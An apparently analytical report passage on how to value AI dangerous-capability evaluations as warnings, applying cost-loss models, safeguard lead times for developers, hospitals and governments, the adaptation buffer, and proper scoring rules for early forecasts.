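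Safeguards also prevent only part of the harm. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts on the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put the risk at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. That estimate fell to 0.4 percent with protections against misuse at AI companies and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, so the two measures together would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk.

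In a more general version of the model, Richardson accounts for partial protection by dividing the cost of protection by the loss it prevents. If the $2 billion of measures prevented nine-tenths of a $100 billion loss, the government's ratio would be 0.022, close to the 0.02 for full protection. Knowing when safeguards are needed matters more when they are weak. If the measures prevented only a tenth of the loss, the ratio would be 0.2 and the warnings would be worth following.

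### A developer

For a developer, protection means delayed releases, slower research and extra security, as OpenAI found when it restricted work on Astra in August 2026. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) adds that an overly strict evaluation can needlessly restrict useful models and make people less likely to trust it when a real risk emerges.

Most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people, so a developer's own ratio can be much higher than society's. Suppose safeguards cost $200 million and would prevent $10 billion of expected harm, of which the developer would bear $400 million in lawsuits and lost business. The ratio is 0.02 for society and 0.5 for the developer. With the suite from the first example, the warnings would be useless to both, because society would do best if the developer always used the safeguards, while the developer would save money by never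 using them.

If a law made the developer liable for $2 billion of the harm, its ratio would fall to 0.1, and the same warnings would be worth 0.6 to it. Developers already build safeguards that no law requires, so they presumably count more than their legal liability as a loss. But a developer that sets its alert threshold by its own costs will tend to set it higher than a government would.

### A hospital

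A hospital can only respond to a warning by making its own systems harder to attack, because it cannot stop a model from crossing a threshold. In May 2026 Health-ISAC, through which health organisations share information about security threats, published *Claude Mythos and its Health Sector Implications*. The bulletin warned that AI tools able to find and exploit unknown software flaws would spread around the world by late 2026.

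The head of Health-ISAC said that security teams would have to install software fixes faster and plan for taking devices offline to do it, according to Health-ISAC's *Mythos-Like AI Tools Raising Healthcare Cyber Stakes*. The technology chief of University Hospitals in Cleveland expected that code might soon change every night and that hospitals would need fully automated testing to keep up, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems push to be 'at the table' on Anthropic's Mythos*. The losses can also be severe. HFMA's *Hospital cyberattacks underscore growing financial and operational risks* describes disruptions that forced two US health systems, in South Carolina and Texas, to use downtime procedures and divert patients.

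These protections have different costs, so one hospital can have several cost-loss ratios. If faster software fixes have a ratio of 0.02, the hospital should adopt them regardless of the evaluation results. If taking scanners out of service for repairs has a ratio of 0.1, a warning can help the hospital decide when to do so.

The hospital's event may also differ from the developer's. Anthropic at first restricted Claude Mythos Preview to vetted organisations, as *Anthropic's Mythos could amplify healthcare cyberattacks* describes, so most attackers could not immediately use the model's abilities. Suppose that in the first example attackers gain the capability in time to matter after only two of the ten crossings, and that the suite warned of both. The hospital then has a hit rate of 100 percent, but 24 of the 26 warnings are false alarms for it. With a ratio of 0.1, following the warnings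 would cost it $260 million, while never protecting would cost only $200 million. The suite's value is therefore −0.33 to the hospital, compared with 0.6 to a developer with the same ratio.

These differences support the argument in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) that no single metric can capture how informative an evaluation is. The paper also proposes that if two evaluations differ only negligibly in what they reveal, only the less burdensome one is necessary. The cost-loss model can help decide what counts as negligible for a given user. In the first example, the user with a ratio of 0.1 saves an average of $5.4 million per occasion by following the warnings. A second suite that raised this saving to $5.5 million would not be worth another $1 million of testing each time.

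### Can anyone price a catastrophe?

Governments put a price on lives whenever they decide how much to spend on safer roads or cleaner air, though some people object that deaths on the scale of a pandemic have no price. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the price US agencies use, about $10 million per life. At that price, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's economic output per head.

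Jones concludes that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe is worthwhile in most of his scenarios, even with no weight on future generations. The exceptions mostly combine a low risk with spending that does little to reduce it. One percent of US GDP is about $850 per person a year, or $8,500 over a decade. Against an expected loss of $100,000 per person, that spending roughly breaks even if it removes 8.5 percent of the risk.

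Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes, even without considering the interests of people in the far future.

These prices are least reliable for the worst outcomes. The $10 million figure reflects what people will pay to avoid small risks to individual lives, and it may not apply when everyone could die at once. Estimates of harm also become less precise the further they go from capability to consequences. The experts and forecasters who reviewed Righetti's work gave ranges spanning about a factor of ten for the number of capable attackers, a hundred for the yearly risk of an epidemic, and a thousand for expected deaths. A cost-loss ratio based on expected deaths would be just as uncertain.

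### Deciding without prices

Utility theory can give a user's ratio without putting a price on anything. Richardson assigns a utility of 1 to the best outcome, in which the user does not protect and nothing happens, and 0 to the worst, an unprotected event. The user then chooses between protecting for certain and a gamble with some chance of the worst outcome and otherwise the best. If the user is indifferent when that chance is 3 percent, protecting has a utility of 0.97 and the user's ratio is 0.03. The formula for *V* stays the same.

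This method also allows for risk aversion. Matte, Boucher and colleagues (2017) object in *Moving beyond the cost–loss ratio* that the usual model assumes users care only about their average expense, which is rarely true in an emergency. Suppose a company worth $100 million can spend $9 million to prevent a loss of $90 million. Its cost-loss ratio is 0.1, but if every halving of its wealth hurts it equally, it should protect whenever the chance of the loss is above about 4 percent. For this company, the relative value of the suite from the first example falls from 0.6 to 0.28, because always protecting is now a more attractive alternative.

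A developer can usually choose among several levels of protection, but the standard measure covers only yes-or-no decisions. Laugesen, Thyer and colleagues (2023) note this further restriction in *Flexible forecast value metric suitable for a wide range of decisions* and propose a measure based on expected utility that can handle more kinds of decision.

Utility theory works only with preferences people already have. An official may know that a six-month delay is better than a 10 percent chance of an epidemic, but have no firm view on whether it is better than a chance of one in 1,000 or one in 10,000. For severe dangers, the ratio may well be in that range. People's preferences also differ, and the theory does not determine whose should be used when a company's choice puts the public at risk.

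### Extreme losses and events that happen once

A user may be able to withstand the average loss but not a run of bad luck. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, works through an example with 30 occasions, a base rate of one in 30 and a cost-loss ratio of 0.1. The average loss is lowest with a false alarm rate of 8 percent, but extreme total losses are smallest at 23 percent. Moving from 8 to 23 percent raises the imagined system's hit rate from 47 to 75 percent. It also raises the average loss by about a fifth, but cuts the chance of two or more unwarned events from about 10 percent to under 3. The difference grows as events become rarer, so users who fear ruin should accept many more false alarms than they would to minimize their average loss.

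For extremely rare events, acting on warnings can do more harm than good on average. If an event happens once in 1,000 occasions and the ratio α is 0.1, a system that catches 80 percent of events lowers the average loss only if its false alarm rate is below 0.7 percent. Stephenson finds that hit rates typically fall towards zero for more extreme events, in which case warnings lower the average loss only if they are much rarer than the events. His result assumes that α is above the base rate. If the loss is so large that α is below the base rate, always protecting gives a lower average loss than never protecting, so a warning system has to do better than always protecting.

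Some catastrophes could happen only once, so no society would live through enough of them for its losses to average out. The rule of acting when the probability exceeds α still applies, because expected utility covers a single choice as well as a long series. But any measured *V* is unreliable for these catastrophes, because it depends on a base rate, a hit rate and a false alarm rate that nobody can observe if the first event would end all record-keeping. A developer can estimate these rates from milder crossings only by assuming that its tests detect severe dangers equally well.

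A user who would accept no chance of catastrophe has a ratio of zero. That user should always protect, and an evaluation would be worth something to them only if it proved the danger was absent. But money and staff spent on one danger are not available for others, so almost everyone who sets a budget accepts some risk.

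## What extra time buys

The basic cost-loss model treats protection as instant. On that assumption, nobody would want an early warning, because a later one would usually be more accurate and protect just as well. Early warning earns credit only if the model accounts for the time protection takes.

### Adding time to the cost-loss model

Let τ be the lead time, and let *e*(τ) be the share of the loss that protection averts if the user starts work when the warning arrives. A user who protects after a correct warning pays *C* and still suffers the rest of the loss, so each hit saves *eL* − *C*. Each false alarm costs *C*, as before. Dividing the net saving by the saving from a perfect forecast that comes early enough to avert the whole loss gives

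V = [e × H × o − α(H × o + F(1 − o))] / [o(1 − α)]

The formula compares following the warnings with never protecting, which is the right comparison when α is at least as high as the base rate.

Electricity companies face a similar problem with ice. De-icing crews can prevent only part of the damage, so *A Weather Foundation Model for the Power Grid* (2025) adapts the cost-loss model to count only the avoidable loss. In an illustrative case where sending a crew costs $50,000 and the avoidable loss is $400,000, using the forecasts instead of the local climate record achieved about 57 percent of the savings that perfect information would bring.

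For AI, suppose a crossing would cost an unprotected user $100 million, protection costs $10 million, and crossings happen on 10 of 100 occasions. All the figures in the next table are invented. As lead time increases, the hit rate falls, the false alarm rate rises, and protection becomes more complete. The two money columns are totals over the 100 occasions, in millions of dollars.

| Lead time | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Share of loss averted (*e*) | Net saving from hits | Cost of false alarms | *V* |
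|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 90% | 5% | 20% | 90 | 45 | 0.05 |
| 6 months | 80% | 10% | 60% | 400 | 90 | 0.34 |
| 12 months | 60% | 20% | 90% | 480 | 180 | 0.33 |
| 24 months | 40% | 25% | 100% | 360 | 225 | 0.15 |

The three-month warnings are the most accurate but leave too little time to do much. The two-year warnings leave enough time to avert everything, but most are false and they miss six crossings in ten. If protection were instant, *V* would be 0.85, 0.70, 0.40 and 0.15, and the three-month warnings would look best. A score that only counted months would rank the two-year warnings first.

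The six-month and twelve-month warnings perform almost equally well here, and which is better depends on the user's cost of protection. A user with a cost-loss ratio below about 0.086 does better with the twelve-month warnings, because false alarms do that user little harm. Above that ratio, the six-month warnings are better.

Longer lead time also lets a user act with less certainty. The user should protect when the probability exceeds α/*e*, which is 50 percent at three months, 17 percent at six, 11 percent at twelve and 10 percent at twenty-four. A weak signal can therefore justify starting work two years ahead but not three months ahead, when most of the work would come too late. A scoring rule can allow for this by setting a different risk level for early warnings.

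### How protection builds up

The best lead time depends heavily on the shape of *e*(τ). The next table varies only that shape, using the hit rates and false alarm rates from the example.

| How protection builds up | *V* at 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the first table | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Straight line, complete at 24 months | −0.03 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
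| Step: nothing before 6 months, everything from then on | −0.15 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Levelling off: 39%, 63%, 86% and 98% | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| Ready after 6 months, with the harm spread over two years | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.15 |

A straight line fits work done at a steady rate on parts that matter equally, such as replacing a hospital's old devices one by one. It is the only shape in the table for which the longest lead time is best. A curve that levels off fits an organisation that repairs its most exposed systems first.

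A step function fits protection that does nothing until it is finished. If a developer has secured nine of the ten routes by which a thief could copy its model, the thief can still use the tenth. The most valuable warning then arrives with just enough time to finish the work before the crossing. A warning a month later than that has negative value, because the user pays for protection that isn't ready in time.

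The last row represents a danger that causes harm gradually, such as a steady rise in fraud. Suppose that safeguards take six months to build and the harm would be spread evenly over the two years after the crossing. A developer with no notice would be exposed for six months but could still avert 75 percent of the harm. With three months' notice, it could avert 87.5 percent. In this case accuracy matters more than lead time, and even a late detection is useful. The step is more realistic when the worst harm could happen at once or, like the theft of a model, cannot be reversed.

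A developer can estimate its own curve by asking its engineers how much it would lose from a delay. *Time-Critical Reasoning* (2013) defines the "expected cost of delayed action" as the expected value of the best action taken now minus that of the best action taken later. The best action may differ between the two dates. A developer with a year's notice might build new filters, while one with a month's notice might restrict the model to a few customers. The measure includes the value of that restriction, which an estimate based only on unfinished filters would leave out.

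### Do longer tornado warnings save lives?

Researchers have compared the lead times of tornado warnings with deaths and injuries. In *Tornado Warnings, Lead Times, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2008) studied tornadoes in the contiguous United States from 1986 to 2002. Warnings reduced injuries by more than 40 percent at some lead times. Deaths fell as lead time rose to about 15 minutes, but longer lead times did not clearly reduce them further. Chatwin, in a student paper, notes that tornadoes with more than 30 minutes' notice were as deadly in Simmons and Sutter's model as those with no warning, and describes the evidence on deaths as inconclusive.

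The benefit would naturally level off, since a family that needs ten minutes to reach a shelter gains little from another twenty. It is harder to explain why a longer warning would do no better than none. In *Early Tornado Warnings Not Always Helpful*, Simmons told Live Science that people with more time might do something dangerous, such as trying to outrun the storm by car. Eight of the 23 people killed in a recent group of tornadoes were in cars, but Simmons did not know whether they were fleeing. The researchers had no information on how the people in their own data died.

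A better explanation may be that the Weather Service gives its longest warnings for the most destructive tornadoes, which also kill the most people. Unless a statistical model fully corrects for a tornado's strength, long warnings will look less useful than they are. The same problem would arise with AI if developers gave the earliest warnings about the most dangerous capabilities and someone then compared lead times with damage.

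*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* finds that tornadoes kill and injure more people in areas where a larger share of earlier warnings were false, presumably because residents respond less. A one-standard-deviation increase in an area's false alarm ratio raises expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent and expected injuries by 14 to 32 percent. False alarms and lead time affect casualties by about the same amount. The paper concludes that the Weather Service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes.

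This estimates the trade-off involved in scoring evaluations, though the figures don't carry over to AI. The public can ignore tornado warnings without immediate penalty. A developer's staff have procedures to follow after an alert, so false alarms may weaken their response less. But each false alarm is also much more disruptive for a developer than for a household that shelters in its basement.

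### Acting now or waiting for a better forecast

An early warning lets its user wait for the next forecast before paying for anything, while a late one does not. The plain model leaves out this option because it treats each decision as separate.

Meteorologists began to study linked decisions in the 1980s. Wilks, in *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts*, explains the dynamic cost-loss model that Murphy and colleagues published in 1985. Epstein and Murphy extended it in 1988 to weather in which one day's conditions depend on the day before. In the model, a fruit grower decides each night whether to protect a crop from frost, and can lose the crop only once. To solve the problem, one finds the best choice for the last night and then works backwards a night at a time.

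Suppose *m* is the expected cost of all later nights if the grower decides well. Protecting tonight costs *C* + *m*. Not protecting costs *pL* + (1 − *p*)*m*, because a lost crop needs no further protection. The grower should therefore protect tonight when

p > C / (L − m)

If protection costs $2,000 a night and the crop is worth $50,000, the grower should protect it on the last night of the season if the chance of frost exceeds 4 percent. Earlier in the season, when the grower expects another $25,000 of costs, the threshold is 8 percent. For a catastrophe, the loss is so much larger than the later costs that adjusting the threshold for them hardly matters. The adjustment matters more for a company that would have to pay for the same safeguard every month to prevent a moderate loss.

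The frost model has a new event every night, whereas a warning about AI is more often about a single event, with forecasts that improve as it approaches. *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?* (Jewson, Scher and Messori, 2020) analyses that case using an outdoor event planned for Saturday. The organiser can cancel on Thursday at a cost of *C*₂ or wait for Friday's better forecast, when cancelling costs more, *C*₁. Going ahead in bad weather costs more still, *L*.

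Two probabilities decide the matter. One is *p*′, the chance, judged on Thursday, that Friday's forecast will be bad enough to make the organiser cancel. The other is *p̂*, the chance of bad weather if the organiser goes ahead after seeing Friday's forecast. Waiting costs *p*′*C*₁ + (1 − *p*′)*p̂L* on average, so the organiser should cancel on Thursday when

p′ > (C₂ − p̂L) / (C₁ − p̂L)

If cancelling costs the same on both days, the right-hand side is 1 and the organiser should always wait. To apply the rule, the organiser needs to know both Thursday's probability of rain and how much the forecast is likely to change. If forecasts are well calibrated and their errors are normally distributed, the likely change can be calculated from past accuracy. Its variance is the error variance at the longer horizon minus the error variance at the shorter one. In the temperature forecasts that Jewson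 and colleagues used, typical errors of 4.2 and 3.8 degrees imply a typical change of about 1.8 degrees. A developer that measured its forecast errors at several horizons could estimate the value of waiting in a similar way.

Jewson and colleagues compared their rule with always deciding early, always waiting, and applying the plain cost-loss rule again each day. On 10,000 simulated cases, none of these ever beat their rule. On 2,760 summer days of real temperature forecasts for Stockholm, their rule did best at most cost settings, though applying the plain rule each day sometimes did slightly better.

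The gains can be modest. *A Dynamic Decision Model Applied to Hurricane Landfall* (Regnier and Harr, 2006) models officials who prepare for a hurricane while expecting the forecasts to improve as it approaches. In simulations based on historical storm tracks for Norfolk, Virginia, and Galveston, Texas, officials who planned for the later forecasts saved up to 8 percent compared with those who made each decision as if no better forecast were coming.

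### Waiting when protection takes time

In the Saturday example, cancelling works equally well on either day, but a developer that waits may pay more and get less protection. Suppose it receives one of the twelve-month warnings from the first table, so the chance of a crossing is 25 percent. Starting protection now costs $10 million and averts 90 percent of a $100 million loss. Another round of tests in six months has a one-third probability of raising the chance of a crossing to 60 percent and a two-thirds probability of lowering it to 7.5 percent. Starting protection after those tests costs $12 million and averts 60 percent of the loss.

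The developer can also spend $1 million now to start the slowest parts of the work, such as hiring staff and ordering equipment. If the next test results are bad, it spends the other $11 million and averts 90 percent of the loss. The table gives expected costs in millions of dollars.

| Choice today | Spending on protection | Remaining loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect now | 10.0 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
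| Wait for the next tests | 4.0 | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| Start the slowest parts, then decide | 4.7 | 7.0 | 11.7 |

If protection were complete whenever it began, waiting would cost $9 million and protecting now would cost $10 million, so the developer should wait. But if starting later makes protection less complete, waiting is the worst choice. Even if the next tests were perfect, waiting would cost $13 million, slightly more than the cost of acting today on a warning that has a one in four chance of being right.

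Starting with only the slowest parts of preparation is cheapest because the developer can wait for better information before paying for the rest. Much of the value of a twelve-month warning may therefore come from allowing cheap preparation, which a developer can justify even when the dangerous capability is unlikely to arrive. A score will undervalue such warnings if it is based on only two possible responses, doing nothing and building everything.

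Faster protection has the same effect as a better forecast. Regnier (2020), in *What Is Six Hours Worth?*, used US National Hurricane Center forecasts from 2014 to 2018 to study officials who must decide 48 to 72 hours before a storm. In some regions, every six hours they cut from the notice they need can reduce the false alarm rate by more than 10 percent, because they can rely on a later forecast. In the example with a step, a developer that cut its building time from twelve months to six would raise the best available *V* from 0.40 to 0.70 without improving any test.

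### When short-range forecasts can replace long-range ones

Millner and Heyen (2018), in *Prediction*, ask how accuracy at each lead time contributes to the value of a forecasting system. In their model, a decision-maker receives new forecasts for all future periods in every period and adjusts to changing conditions. Early warning saves money because large, sudden adjustments cost more than gradual ones of the same total size.

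They first consider a small improvement in accuracy at one lead time, ignoring how it interacts with forecasts at other lead times. Under their simple assumptions about prior uncertainty, the value of accuracy *n* steps ahead, relative to accuracy one step ahead, is the product of three terms. The first is discounting, which lowers the value because distant benefits count for less. The second is prior uncertainty, which raises it because people know less about the distant future. The third is the benefit of early warning, which gives more time for gradual adjustment.

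The benefit of earlier warning levels off quickly. With a discount factor of 0.95 and an adjustment cost that Millner and Heyen consider fairly large, the early-warning term is 1 for a forecast one step ahead, 1.32 for two steps and 1.45 for four, and it never exceeds 1.46. The uncertainty term can still make distant forecasts look more valuable overall.

The result changes when the model allows for updates. An accurate short-range forecast can later correct a poor long-range one, so the two are partial substitutes. Millner and Heyen gave their decision-maker a fixed amount of accuracy to divide among lead times. The decision-maker put most of it into forecasts one to four steps ahead and very little into forecasts more than ten steps ahead, even when adjustment was very costly.

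If a developer updates its forecasts every quarter, four steps is a year. This suggests putting most effort into forecasts up to a year ahead, but two of the model's assumptions limit how far the result applies to AI. First, the model assumes that a decision-maker can always adjust at some cost, but a developer may be unable to do a year's worth of security work in a month, however much money it spends. Millner and Heyen acknowledge that when actions take a fixed time to produce outcomes, decisions benefit from forecasts that are accurate that far ahead. Second, the model assumes that decision-makers don't affect the conditions they are trying to predict. This is roughly true of a hospital but not of a leading developer, which can postpone the crossing by slowing its own training.

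### How long AI safeguards take

There is little evidence on how long it takes to protect against AI, and the best-documented case is OpenAI's work on Astra. In the 27 days between its first announcement about the Critical level and the model's release, OpenAI restricted internal use, moved research into more secure environments and finished the safeguards for release. The full effort took about seven months, counting the cyber safeguards OpenAI had been adding since February. A developer starting from nothing in August would probably have needed much longer than four weeks.

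Safeguards also have different deadlines. If a model reaches OpenAI's High level before release, the months in between add to the time available for preparing safeguards. That extra time isn't available at the Critical level, because safeguards must cover development too. Security against theft has the earliest deadline, because a thief can copy a model as soon as it exists. It may also take the longest to prepare. For AI research, OpenAI plans to be well into its large investments in security before a model is near the Critical level.

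To repair software, someone has to find the flaw, the maintainers have to write and test a fix, and every user has to install it. Publishing a fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to locate the flaw, so anyone slow to install the fix may be in more danger than before. Hospitals are often slow because some repairs mean taking medical devices out of service, as the head of Health-ISAC warned. For them, the relevant lead time runs until they have repaired their last important device.

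Some protections against biological attack, such as mandatory screening of DNA orders, need new laws. A legislature could easily take more than a year to pass one, and suppliers would then need time to comply. Governments therefore have more use for an uncertain two-year warning than most companies do.

### The adaptation buffer

The public often has more time than the developer, because most attackers cannot use a capability on the day a leading company first creates it. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between the first demonstration of a capability and the point when it becomes widely accessible (*Helen Toner*, a podcast interview on The Cognitive Revolution).

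Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that using the buffer well is a more realistic and less authoritarian response to possible misuse by terrorists and other attackers than having governments stop advanced AI from spreading. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had made a related case in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They note that controlling which systems companies build and how those systems spread becomes harder as the number of developers grows, and also blocks beneficial uses. They urge societies to complement such controls with adaptation, meaning steps that reduce the harm from a capability that has spread to a given extent.

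AISI's comparison of open-weight and closed models suggests a buffer of roughly seven months in cyber security. Health-ISAC similarly forecast that tools like Claude Mythos Preview would spread worldwide within about six to eight months of Anthropic's announcement.

The public's notice is the developer's lead time plus the buffer, minus any delay in telling the public. If a developer expects a crossing three months ahead, the buffer is seven months, and the developer waits four months to publish, the public gets six months' notice.

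The buffer also makes it more valuable to detect crossings as they happen. Suppose a test does this with a hit rate of 90 percent and a false alarm rate of 2 percent, and the public then has six months to prepare. With the costs from the first example and 60 percent of the loss averted, *V* is 0.48, which is higher than for any of the advance forecasts in the first table. Developers may still need those forecasts for their own safeguards.

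This depends on the buffer existing. If someone steals the model on the day it crosses the threshold, attackers have the capability at once, and the same detection may come too late to help. If a developer uses a dangerous model internally for months without saying so, the public loses that part of the buffer. The buffer's length may also differ between fields, and a period long enough to repair software may be too short to build up vaccine production or pass a law on DNA screening.

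Because the protections differ so much, a score should measure an evaluation at the lead times its users need. The ranges below are judgments based on limited evidence.

| Protection | When it must be ready | Evidence on timing | Lead times to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on internal use | At the crossing | About four weeks for Astra | 1–3 months |
| Filters, monitoring and access controls | At release, or at the crossing for a Critical model | About seven months of additions at OpenAI | 3–12 months |
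| Security against theft | Before the crossing | Large investments, with no clear duration | 12–24 months |
| Software repairs | When attackers gain the capability | A buffer of about seven months in one cyber test | 0–6 months before the crossing |
| New laws and public health defences | When attackers gain the capability | Probably more than a year | 12–24 months |

An evaluation needs separate scores for filters and security, even when both protect the same model. Six months of reliable warning could be excellent for planning a release but nearly useless for deciding when to rebuild a data centre's security.

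## Scoring rules that reward early warning

If a score gives extra credit for early warnings, developers and outside experts who know this may announce a danger before the evidence justifies it. A good score rewards people for knowing about a danger early without giving them a reason to exaggerate it.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe, and strictly proper if any other probability gives a worse expected score. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) explains that such a rule encourages sincerity because honesty is in the forecaster's own interest.

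The Brier score is strictly proper. Suppose an expert believes that there is a 30 percent chance of a crossing and reports a probability *x*. The expected score is

0.3 × (1 − x)² + 0.7 × x² = 0.21 + (x − 0.3)²

which is lowest when *x* is 0.3. Reporting 50 percent instead would add 0.04 to the expected penalty.

A small change to the formula can remove this property. If the penalty is the absolute difference between the report and the outcome, rather than its square, the expected penalty is 0.3(1 − *x*) + 0.7*x*, or 0.3 + 0.4*x*, so the expert does best by reporting zero. Forecasters would then report no risk for every danger they considered less likely than not, including many that justify starting work on safeguards.

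### Extra credit for each month of notice

The simplest way to reward early warning is to multiply the credit for a hit by its lead time. Suppose a hit with lead time τ earns *g*τ, a false alarm costs *f*, and staying silent earns nothing. A forecaster who puts the chance of a crossing at *p* gains on average by warning if *pg*τ is greater than (1 − *p*)*f*, which means

p > f / (f + gτ)

The right-hand side falls as τ rises, so the forecaster can be less certain when giving an earlier warning. This is the right incentive if *g*τ matches the value of the extra time.

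The next table uses the invented example from the previous section, in which protection costs $10 million and an unprotected crossing costs $100 million. It compares the actual saving from a hit, *eL* − *C*, with a credit that is proportional to lead time and scaled to equal that saving at six months. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Lead time | Real saving from a hit | Warn if chance exceeds | Proportional credit | Warn if chance exceeds |
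|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10 | 50% | 25 | 29% |
| 6 months | 50 | 17% | 50 | 17% |
| 12 months | 80 | 11% | 100 | 9% |
| 24 months | 90 | 10% | 200 | 5% |
| 5 years | 90 | 10% | 500 | 2% |

With one year of lead time, the two rules encourage similar behavior, but with five years, proportional credit rewards alarmism. A forecaster could warn of 50 dangers, be wrong about 49, and still have a net score of $10 million, while the people who acted on the warnings would lose $400 million. Credit should therefore stop growing once users have all the time they need. If protection does nothing until it is finished, credit should be zero for warnings that leave too little time to build it and constant for all earlier warnings.

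Probability forecasts have a similar problem if the weight on a forecast depends on the outcome. Suppose a scorer doubles the Brier error whenever a crossing occurs, because crossings matter more. A forecaster who believes the chance is 40 percent then gets the best expected score by reporting 57 percent. Allen (2023), in *Weighted scoringRules*, describes software for scores that emphasise particular outcomes, and warns that some weights make a score improper.

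Weighting forecasts does not discourage honesty if the scorer fixes the weights in advance and applies them whatever happens. A scorer could, for example, count every twelve-month forecast three times as heavily as every three-month forecast. Each forecaster would still do best by being honest at both horizons, but those with real knowledge a year ahead would gain the most.

### Averaging the score over time

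When forecasters can revise a forecast, a scorer can reward early knowledge by scoring the forecast they hold on each day and averaging the results. Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *FutureSim*, use such a score to test AI agents. The agents read a replay of the news from January to March 2026 and forecast 330 events, and they can revise their forecasts each simulated day. The time-weighted score is

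TW = 100 × Σ over questions [ (1/n) × Σ over open days (daily score) ]

where *n* is the number of days the question is open. The daily score is 1 minus the sum of squared errors over the possible answers. It is 1 for a certain and correct forecast, 0 for no forecast, and −1 for certainty in a wrong answer. Goel and colleagues prove that the daily score is proper. It is also demanding, since many of the agents they tested did worse than if they had made no forecasts at all.

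To see how averaging affects the scoring of early warnings, suppose two forecasters give yearly forecasts of a crossing. Both raise their forecast from 10 to 90 percent, one after month 3 and the other after month 9. The table gives their average Brier scores over twelve months, where lower is better.

| | Crossing at the end of month 12 | No crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Moved after month 3 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
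| Moved after month 9 | 0.61 | 0.21 |

The first forecaster was wrong for three months and nearly right for nine, for an average score of (3 × 0.81 + 9 × 0.01)/12, or 0.21. Moving early helps the score if a crossing comes and hurts it by the same amount if none does, so switching from 10 to 90 percent in any month improves the expected score only if the forecaster thinks a crossing is more likely than not. That condition is the same in month 4 as in month 10, so forecasters benefit from knowing early that a crossing is likely but have no incentive to guess early.

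Goel and colleagues also define a version for several competing agents, which subtracts the average score of the others each day. This gives the most credit to a forecaster who sees a danger before anyone else, and it is still proper, because forecasters cannot change what the others score. But it also gives them a reason to keep their evidence secret. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) found that nine of the ten highest-ranked forecasters on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, had left comments on at most 21 percent of the questions they forecast. A top-ten forecaster said they had come to comment less because sharing did not benefit them. If companies that test AI models competed on such a score, they might hold back findings that governments and hospitals need early.

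Prizes for the top few places give forecasters another reason to misstate their uncertainty. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a perfectly informed forecaster in a tournament with five questions and 30 other players. Honest forecasts put this player in the top three 13.5 percent of the time. Misstating the uncertainty on two questions raised that to 17.3 percent.

### Questions that close as soon as the event happens

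A question such as "Will a model cross this threshold by the end of next year?" stays open until the deadline only if the answer is no. If a model crosses the threshold in March, the question closes in March. Averaging the daily scores over the days the question was open therefore gives an improper score, even though each daily score is proper.

Take a question that lasts at most two days. The chance of a crossing is 0.2 on the first day and 0.2 on the second, and the chance of no crossing is 0.6. The honest forecast on the first morning is therefore 0.4. Let *x* be the forecast the expert actually reports. If the crossing comes on the first day, the question closes and *x* determines the whole score. Otherwise the question stays open for both days, and *x* determines only half of it. The part of the expected score that depends on *x* is

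0.2 × (1 − x)² + 0.2 × ½(1 − x)² + 0.6 × ½x² = 0.3 × (1 − x)² + 0.3 × x²

This is lowest at *x* = 0.5. The expert should overstate the danger because the average gives the first forecast twice as much weight if the crossing comes immediately.

The distortion grows the longer a question stays open. Sempere and Lawsen give the example of an event with a 10 percent chance of happening within two weeks and no chance of happening in the rest of the year. During the first two weeks, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting 74 percent. They found that several platforms use this scoring method, including Good Judgment Open, which draws its "superforecasters" from the top 2 percent of its participants. On one of its questions, about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office, the forecasts were too high at first, roughly as one would expect from the incentive. They doubt that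 the forecasters did this consciously.

A fixed scoring period removes the incentive. The scorer keeps the question in the average until its planned end and counts an error of zero for each day after the event. In the two-day example, the first-day forecast then has half the weight in every case. The expression becomes 0.2(1 − *x*)² + 0.3*x*², which is lowest at the honest forecast of 0.4. The problem does not arise in this form in FutureSim, because the agents can see each question's closing date from the start.

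### Rewards that arrive early

Even with a fixed scoring period, forecasters may care more about rewards that come sooner. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, show that this also breaks honesty if forecasters receive their reward as soon as the event happens. Let *p* be the chance of the event, *p*₁ the chance that it happens early, and *r* the extra weight that a forecaster puts on an early reward. Under the Brier score, the best report is

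(p + p₁r) / (1 + p₁r)

With *p* = 0.4, *p*₁ = 0.2 and *r* = 1, the best report is again 0.5. A forecaster who values an early reward twice as much as a late one has the same incentive as one whose early score counts double.

Hoga and Lehmann looked for this effect in forecasts by 202 people on Metaculus, which awards reputation points soon after each question resolves. They compared 775 scheduled events, such as elections, with 798 that could happen at any time before a deadline. When forecasters gave a 25 percent chance, the scheduled events happened 23.2 percent of the time and the unscheduled ones 17.1 percent. The gap remained after Hoga and Lehmann balanced the topics and compared each person's forecasts for the two kinds of event.

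Impatience may not fully explain this pattern. People may also overestimate how often the existing situation changes, which would have much the same effect. Whatever the cause, crossings of danger thresholds are unscheduled events, so the probabilities people forecast for them may well be too high.

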